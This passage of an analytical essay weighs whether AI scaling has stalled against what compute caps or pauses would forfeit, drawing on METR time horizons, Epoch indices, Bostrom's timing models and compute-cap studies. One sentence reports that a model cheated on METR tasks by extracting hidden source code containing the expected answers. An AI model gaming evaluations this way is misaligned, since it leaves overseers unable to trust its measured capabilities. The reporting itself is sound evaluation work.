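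Neither source contradicts itself, because neither claims outright that little would be lost by forgoing the next models. The op-ed says openly that slowing AI is the purpose, because further training might cause overwhelming disruption to society and national security. Its claims about what the next models would bring are largely about harm.

The supporters' best reply is that "transformative" describes the size of an effect, not whether it is good or bad. To work out what a limit would forfeit overall, we have to subtract the harm it is expected to prevent from the benefits it forgoes, so premise 3 is false as it stands. Dario Amodei argues this way in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believes slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used the time to make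 models safer.

To put a dollar value on such harm, the economist Chad Jones starts from the $10 million that the US government generally uses as the value of a statistical life when it sets safety rules, according to the business school's account of his work (Stanford GSB, 2026). On that basis, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US economic output per person (about $86,000).

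For some 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion. Suppose that all the value in the invented example went to them, and that growth resumed at the old rate after a two-year pause. With b at $100 billion, the pause would cost $1.26 trillion over ten years, and it would be worth its cost if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.04 percentage points. With b at $5 trillion, it would cost $63 trillion and would have to lower the risk by nearly two points. The required reduction in risk therefore grows with the value that a supporter of the pause expects from the next models. The method is crude because it takes a figure meant for small risks to individuals and applies it to the death of everyone, and it leaves out future generations.

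A person can consistently expect huge benefits from a technology and still want to stop it. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that extends a model by Jones, considers a case in which AI brings 30 percent growth a year and a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe. In that case, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 30 times a year's consumption, and then turn it off. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more.

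But this reply changes the claim. A supporter who relies on it says that a limit is worth what it gives up, and can no longer say that it gives up little. Scher and colleagues already argue this way about their draft agreement.

### Whether a delay is a loss

Supporters can add that a delay only postpones the benefits. Suppose a pause delays the whole path of annual value by d years, and that annual value eventually levels off. Up to any chosen end date, the world then spends d more years at today's level and d fewer at the final level. By the cost formula, the total cost is d times the difference between the two levels. If AI would eventually add $50 trillion a year, a two-year delay would cost $100 trillion, even though that is only 2 percent of the gain from a century at the final level.

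Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) uses the same geometry and finds that the value of all progress arriving a year sooner depends on how humanity ends. If the end comes at a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, faster progress replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final, much higher quality. If progress itself brings about the end, for instance through a technology that destroys humanity, the end also comes a year sooner, and the only net effect is the loss of a year at today's quality. By the same reasoning, delaying all progress by a year would in that case add a year at today's quality with no overall loss. Forethought takes no position on which ending is likelier. The result also assumes that all progress speeds up or slows down together, whereas a limit on AI would not restrict most other technology.

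The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued on both sides of this question, depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the enormous number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. He calculated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, whenever they occur, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive has to weigh that risk against the chance that those people die before the benefits come.

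Bostrom (2026) takes up that second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 124 million over a two-year pause, and the loss is permanent for those whom better medicine would have saved. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

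That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would drop to 33 percent. Once Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better. The best delay in his models is usually somewhere between a few months and a few years. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and when there is hardly any progress, waiting mostly means that more people die.

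So the appeal to delay can support a short pause that developers use well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason to pause: safety research takes time, and each generation of models has to be safe enough before the next. But some supporters want a halt with no end date. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. The annual loss keeps growing for as long as such a halt lasts, and its supporters can justify it only by the harm it would prevent.

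## What "stalled" can mean, and what the evidence supports

People who say that scaling has stalled may mean any of four things. Each needs different evidence, and only some of them would mean that a limit on compute forfeits little value.

### Four meanings of "stalled"

In the mildest sense, "stalled" means that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. A developer can confirm this by training a series of models of increasing size and plotting the loss, as Kaplan and colleagues did. In the earlier example, the loss fell by 0.33 and then by 0.29. Limits on AI would then forfeit little value only if a model's value levels off along with its loss, and it may not. The fall of 0.29 could be worth more than the fall of 0.33 if it makes the model good enough for a business to trust it with a job.

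Others mean that larger pretraining runs no longer bring noticeable gains. To confirm that, a developer would have to train two models that differ tenfold in pretraining compute, give both the same post-training and inference compute, and find no difference in test results or users' judgments. One such result might come from bad data or a bug, so several developers would need to replicate it. If they did, a cap on pretraining alone would forfeit little value, but a cap on all training compute, including reinforcement learning, might still forfeit a lot.

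In its strongest sense, "stalled" means that frontier capability as a whole has stopped rising, whatever developers try. Confirming this would require the best scores on several tests that still have room for improvement to stay flat for longer than the usual gap between major releases. A limit at the present scale would then forfeit little value, even if it covered post-training and experiments, unless it prevented a discovery that would have ended the stall.

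Finally, some people use "stalled" to mean that progress continues but is increasingly expensive. Economists could check this by tracking spending on research and training per unit of gain on a stable scale of capability. A limit saves developers that spending, so its net cost is the forfeited value minus the savings. Suppose the next tenfold increase in compute would add $10 billion of value a year. If it costs $1 billion, it pays for itself in about five weeks. If it costs $100 billion, it takes ten years, and developers might not invest even without a law. Rising costs therefore make a limit cheap only when the cost of progress approaches its value.

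### The disappointing models of 2024 and 2025

The idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains spread in November 2024, with reports about OpenAI's Orion. Google and Anthropic reportedly had similar trouble with their next flagship models, according to News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, also thought that gains from pretraining had stalled.

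The reports compared new models with their developers' hopes, but a model can disappoint its developer and still be better than the last one. We also can't tell from disappointment alone whether progress has really plateaued or is slowing as the scaling law predicts.

Pretraining might really flatten if developers run out of good data. News Anyway puts the supply of high-quality public text at 10 to 50 trillion tokens, and the needs of a model with a trillion parameters at about 20 trillion. These figures are only a rough guide, since an AI model wrote the article. At six operations per parameter per token, training that model would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With the same ratio of tokens to parameters, 10 trillion tokens would support a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 50 trillion a run of 7.5 × 10^26. All of these runs are at least 30 times the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaties. A shortage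 of text could therefore mean that a cap at 10^27 FLOP would forfeit almost nothing, without reducing what a cap at 10^24 would forfeit.

OpenAI's GPT-5 revived the doubts in August 2025, before Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, recalls that GPT-5 made only marginal gains on benchmarks and that many fans liked talking to it less than to its predecessor. But GPT-5 did much better on long tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By those figures, GPT-5 could finish programming tasks that take a person three hours, compared with 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 eight months earlier. So the same model could look like evidence of a stall or of rapid progress, depending on the test.

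### What the measurements show

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, scores rose at roughly the faster pace.

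The points have no obvious meaning, but Epoch has a rule of thumb for converting them to time horizons. The futurist Ramez Naam describes it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* as one doubling of the time horizon for every five points. At fifteen points a year, the time horizon would double every four months.

Scores on some of the hardest tests have risen abruptly. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's most difficult set of mathematics problems. By September 2026, Astra had solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

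ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that the best score was 0.5 percent at the test's release in March 2026 and 62.7 percent, by Astra, that September. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day when the foundation connected it to the test through software with OpenAI's own features for managing context. Astra's training was the same for both September scores, so the rise in such scores is not necessarily all a return on training compute.

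METR's time horizon covers a longer period and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this puts very different tests on a single scale, from software chores of a few seconds to research problems of eight hours. In Lee's list, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time rises from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in just under three years, or a doubling about every 4.7 months.

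METR had originally estimated seven months per doubling. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier revision of the figures, attributes part of the later speed to computing budgets shifting towards reinforcement learning. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the budget and that share could no longer rise so quickly.

METR's latest figures don't show that slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update of 20 November 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace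 it grows tenfold in a year.

The single figures are less exact than they look. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR little to measure its upper limit with. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

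Whether progress appears to have stalled also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 27-minute horizon was about the same as for older models, so a company that needed 80 percent reliability could fairly have said that it gained nothing from this release.

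Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. The November update includes some tasks that require judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But to show a stall, METR would have to repeat such tests with later models and find no improvement.

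METR also spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) on its own version of Epoch's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so something else caused the speed-up. But compute kept growing and may still account for much of the original pace.

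There are good reasons to doubt that progress doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but thinks it's hard to tell by how much. The models Anthropic has released could also fit a single jump followed by the old trend, though thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other possible explanations, including a shift of compute to reinforcement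 learning and developers tuning their models to the metrics.

Nearly all of these doubts concern the acceleration. If they are right, models have kept improving at the earlier pace, which isn't a stall. Only the suspicion about tuning could imply a stall, because capability might hardly have risen at all if developers had gamed every test for years. But models have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew, so developers could not have tuned them to those answers. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that one model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics.

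Frontier capability has therefore not stopped rising, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Returns to pretraining could still be diminishing, because developers simultaneously trained larger models, did more reinforcement learning, allowed more computation at inference and improved the surrounding software. Together, these changes can produce steady gains even if each tenfold increase in pretraining compute reduces loss by less than the last.

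The measurements also can't show whether bigger pretraining runs still help visibly. Bengio and colleagues say they do. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises the more sceptical view of a 12-member expert panel that Stanford University convened. The panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data, that compute for frontier models costs too much, and that smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning will drive the next phase. METR, by contrast, saw no important obstacle in data, compute or algorithms at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. The claim that pretraining alone has levelled off is still defensible, but it supports only the conclusion that a cap on pretraining would forfeit little value.

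### The sceptics' best evidence

Naam doesn't think AI has stalled either. He expects progress to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do in real research, and that adding resources brings diminishing returns.

Naam's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded only 86 percent of the time even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that this length changed little through July 2026. Epoch's rule of thumb suggests four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long. Naam admits the tasks aren't comparable. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would keep the success rate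 down even if the tasks don't get longer.

In November, Naam added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's research horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to the forecasts and a good reason to lower estimates of what the next model will be worth, but the horizon was still growing.

His figures on research effort are more striking. OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. In a follow-up post, Naam explains how severe diminishing returns can be. If output grows as the input raised to an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. OpenAI's two figures would fit an exponent of about 0.1, since 124^0.1 ≈ 1.6. But two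 numbers can't establish a law, and a count of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

Naam also finds weak returns to running many copies of a model in parallel. Extra copies help solve many separate problems faster, but they add much less on a single harder problem. He concludes that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is an argument against runaway acceleration, but the claim that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value doesn't depend on such acceleration, because a limit can forfeit a great deal of steady progress.

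The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. Their economic model also suggests that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work.

The same happened with computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity across industries, estimates that doubling the density of chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Someone who looked only at output per researcher could have concluded by 1990 that chip research was failing. But a law that froze chip density that year would have forfeited enormous economic value.

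AI systems that do research also face rising costs. METR compared them with people in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of working time for each one percent of extra speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR let AI agents spend up to $10,000 a run, but the best agents were cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. METR considers the human figure very uncertain. The agents also started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, so the easy gains were gone.

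The cost of developing frontier models is rising too. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites an unconfirmed figure of $10 billion for the Claude 5.5 family. Those models would cover that cost in a year if they added $10 billion of value annually, and in about five weeks if they added $100 billion. The developer might not earn that much, because customers and competitors get part of the value, so investors can lose money on progress that is well worth its cost. An investor and a legislator may therefore draw different conclusions from the same rising costs.

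An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how badly returns can diminish on a single test. CSET extrapolated that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass about 80 percent of the time and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. But people had already beaten both figures by using existing models more inventively. CSET also points out that shrinking gains may still be worth their cost, because a small improvement can unlock a valuable capability.

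### Why small gains can be worth a lot

Long tasks give the clearest reason for this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. The length at which it succeeds with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693. This improvement raises its score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but raises its chance of completing a 100-step job from 37 to 90 percent.

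*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that task length can grow exponentially even as gains in per-step reliability shrink. To have a 50 percent chance of completing a task of one, two, four or eight steps, a model needs per-step reliability of 50, 71, 84 or 92 percent, respectively. Each doubling in length takes a smaller gain than the last (21 points, then 13, then 8).

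The formula doesn't show that scaling will deliver those gains. Once reliability is high, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability means cutting errors tenfold, which may be very difficult. In CSET's extrapolation, a thousandfold increase in spending only halves the failures. If errors per step fell that slowly, that increase would only double the horizon. If instead each tenfold increase in compute halved the errors, the horizon would double each time. The economic case for scaling depends on which of these rates is closer to the truth.

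To measure how long models stay accurate, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

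All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, so a short test would have shown hardly any benefit from size. The larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The researchers didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family, but they saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking.

Even so, the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so its reliability declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share of mistakes. The more mistakes there were in a model's history, the more it made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well after a long, correct history but still did worse after a history of errors. Scaling alone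 didn't fix this, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers also measured the longest list of numbers each frontier model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have needed about 99.99 percent reliability per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8 percent. So a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

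But model size alone doesn't explain these results. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't complete even four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could complete over 100. Most of that improvement came from post-training and extra computation at inference. Such gains would still be available under a cap on pretraining, but might not be under a cap on a developer's total compute.

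Adding numbers is also very different from running a project. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where there are many possible actions and several plans may be correct.

One mistake usually doesn't ruin a whole task. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests and fix it, and so can a model. If a model is 99 percent reliable per step but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it is effectively 99.9 percent reliable. Better checking can therefore help as much as a more reliable model would, and it may require no extra training compute.

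Steps are not independent in practice, either. If the error rate were constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time would be about three times the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured these lengths at 289 and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. One plausible explanation is that the model fails some tasks however short they are, but completes others that are much longer. Greater reliability on routine steps would help little with the tasks it fails.

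Longer tasks aren't always worth more, either. Suppose a job has about 690 steps and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time. A person could divide the job into ten stretches of 69 steps, check each one and have the model redo it if it failed. Each stretch would take two attempts on average, so the person would make about 20 checks. A model with 99.9 percent reliability per step could attempt the whole job at once and would need about two checks. The 18 checks saved are worth almost nothing if each means glancing at a total, but they are worth more than three weeks of an expert's time if each takes the expert a day.

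## Whether a compute limit would also slow algorithmic progress

Someone can believe that bigger training runs now add little and still expect a great deal from better methods. If a compute limit also slowed the research behind those methods, it would forfeit their value too. It could then be true both that scaling has stalled and that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value.

A compute limit would slow algorithmic progress only if it also restricted research. Caps on single training runs, caps on a developer's total compute and temporary pauses affect research very differently.

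### How much better methods add

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from 1.5 to 10. Suppose a cap limits a developer to a hundredth of the compute it would otherwise use for a training run, while methods keep improving and work equally well under the cap. The last column shows how long the capped developer would take to match what the larger run could do with today's methods.

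| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Years to make up a hundredfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 11.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier models | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 4.2 |
| 3.5-fold | Pretraining and post-training | 3.7 |
| 10-fold | Pretraining and post-training | 2.0 |

The estimates are rough. The 3.5-fold figure from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) has a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

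The way researchers define algorithmic progress also makes it harder to reconcile stalled scaling with the claim that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value. A method that triples efficiency adds as much capability as tripling the compute would. If tripling the compute adds almost nothing, so does the method, although it does make a model of the same quality cheaper to train.

In the invented example, the opponent who valued a tenfold increase in compute at $10 billion a year still had to explain another $126 billion of annual losses from a two-year cap. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they become nine times as efficient in two years, which is 0.95 of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale. So even if the cap stopped all of that progress, a tenfold gain from methods would have to be worth $132 billion a year, 13 times as much as a tenfold gain from compute.

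The opponent therefore needs new methods that let a model do things the old method would not, even with more compute. Training models to reason before they answer may be one such method, as DeepSeek's results in adding long lists of numbers suggest. Researchers have estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but that estimate assumes more pretraining would have produced the same gains.

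### A cap on single training runs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He lists 36 pretraining innovations and, for each, adds up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper.

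None of the 36 totals reaches 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling for a single run in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The largest is 3.9 × 10^23, for a way of training models to predict several tokens at once. Two thirds of the innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement would require approval. Nine took a negligible amount, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Together, the reported experiments took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of Scher and colleagues' estimate for training DeepSeek-R1.

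These figures come from papers, which report the experiments that worked. Developers may use much more compute on failed experiments and on checking that a method still works at scale. The list also omits post-training and whatever closed companies such as OpenAI have kept secret. It doesn't weight innovations by importance, so a cap that blocked only a few could still block most of the progress.

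*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures how much compute some individual innovations save. The researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Together with the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older design, the components reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

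The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The scaling law shows why this can happen. Suppose the reducible loss is a·C^(−α) with the old method and a′·C^(−α′) with the new one, where α′ is larger than α. Setting the two equal gives the compute multiplier of the new method:

multiplier ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponent 1 − α/α′ were 0.2, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the new method's efficiency advantage over the old one by about 1.6. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

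When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, the switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 in algorithmic progress. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations a factor of 2.6, for a combined product of about 3,400. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 may amount to only a factor of 20. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the totals are sensitive to the scaling exponent for LSTMs.

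The researchers conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress, but Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. The two findings can be reconciled because Barnett measures how much compute it takes to invent a method, while the other researchers measure how much the method helps once developers use it at scale. By Barnett's count, inventing the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the draft agreement's ceiling. A cap on training runs would have allowed the invention but kept developers from using it at the scales where it helps most.

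A cap could also make such inventions harder to recognise. A method that works well at large scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the old one, and researchers who can't run the large test may drop it. This is the best argument that a cap on single runs would slow algorithmic progress, but it also counts against the view that scaling has stalled, because if the best methods help mainly in large runs, those runs are very valuable.

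AI scaling can have stalled while limits would still forfeit enormous value if bigger training runs bring little with today's methods but a new design makes them worthwhile again, as the Transformer did for developers whose LSTMs had gained less from scale. A permanent cap on compute would then forfeit a lot once the new design arrived. But the stall would be temporary, and a cap that expired before the new design arrived would forfeit little.

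Capping scale could speed up research on methods, because developers would have to look for other ways to improve their models. Barnett thinks strict caps might shift research towards methods that take less compute to develop and suit smaller models. Chips freed by a cap would help only a little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90 percent. Moving all of that 10 percent into experiments would increase experimental compute by a ninth. A change in what researchers work on might matter more, but nobody has tested whether it would.

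If most experiments use far less compute than a cap on single runs would allow, the cap leaves most research on methods legal. Scher and colleagues seem to have concluded the same, since their draft agreement restricts research separately. A law that also restricted research could forfeit the value of better methods, and someone could oppose it for that reason and still think scaling has stalled. But that objection is to the research restriction, which the law could drop while keeping the cap.

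### A cap on a developer's total compute

A cap on total compute includes the compute used for experiments, so it restricts research directly. Barnett's scenarios are caps of this type. If each developer could have used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. Limiting each developer to eight H100 chips gives about the same result.

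Both limits are extremely strict, so it's surprising that so much progress would survive them. But excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level could start to slow research.

Whitfill and colleagues expect total compute to matter much more. Their model makes algorithmic progress depend on experimental compute, and it has four quantities:

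- H is the time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- E is experimental compute.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C.

First, the time horizon depends only on the product of efficiency and training compute:

H = F(A·C)

Second, experiments improve efficiency, but ideas may get harder to find as efficiency rises. With positive constants c, β and λ:

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

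Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, c·E^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay steady, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, that means λ·g_E = β·g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

Third, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, so that H is proportional to (A·C)^k for some exponent k. The growth rates then add up:

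g_H = k·(g_C + g_A)

Finally, suppose that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate g. Substituting for g_A gives

g_H = k·(1 + λ/β)·g

Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, which halves its growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate k at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, training compute accounts for 51 percent of the growth in time horizons and better methods for 49 percent. Freezing the size of training runs while experiments kept growing would cut the growth rate roughly in half. Freezing both would slow growth further. Efficiency would still rise, but ever more slowly, because A^β would keep growing in the denominator while E^λ stayed the same.

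#### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The model predicts that within a family of AI models trained with the same methods at different sizes, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope is the same in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and measured those of the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

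A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, as it would in a stall. But Meta had trained its Llama models of all sizes on the same text, so the largest had little data for their size. After the researchers adjusted for this, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation, and the line still flattened, but less. The researchers don't consider two families decisive.

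A slope of 0.454 means that using ten times the training compute, with no change in method, multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. This is direct evidence against the broad claim that scaling yields little improvement, at least for models of that generation.

#### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues modeled slower compute growth using OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. The cause of that slowdown is economic, but a legal limit that slowed compute growth equally would have the same effect in the model. Under the slowdown, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and stricter reliability standards because AI systems reach them later, so more of the growth they require happens at the slower pace.

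The time horizon has since grown faster than the seven-month doubling used for these dates, and a milestone that models reach before a slowdown isn't delayed. But the delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data were real. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

An opponent of limits could cite these delays in support of the cost claim. A freeze on total compute, or a moratorium on data centres that lasted long enough to have the same effect, would hold back methods and training at once. (A developer could put off the effect for a while by taking chips away from customers.)

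But the delays are long because more compute still raises the time horizon. If scaling had stalled in the broad sense, k would be close to zero and neither more compute nor better methods would raise the time horizon much, so the limit would delay almost nothing. Anyone who uses this model to show that the limit would forfeit enormous value therefore can't also claim that scaling has stalled in the broad sense.

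To keep both claims, we have to give methods and compute separate exponents:

g_H = k·g_C + m·g_A

The reconciliation depends on k being near zero and m being large. A cap on total compute would then forfeit a lot of value, because g_A still depends on experimental compute, while a cap on single runs would forfeit very little. This position is consistent, but the Llama and Qwen results point to a k well above zero. The Transformer experiments don't support it either, because they suggest that the best methods and large-scale compute make each other more valuable.

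#### Whether research can speed up without more compute

The model's most contestable assumption is that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. It leaves out researchers and rules out AI systems improving their own methods faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

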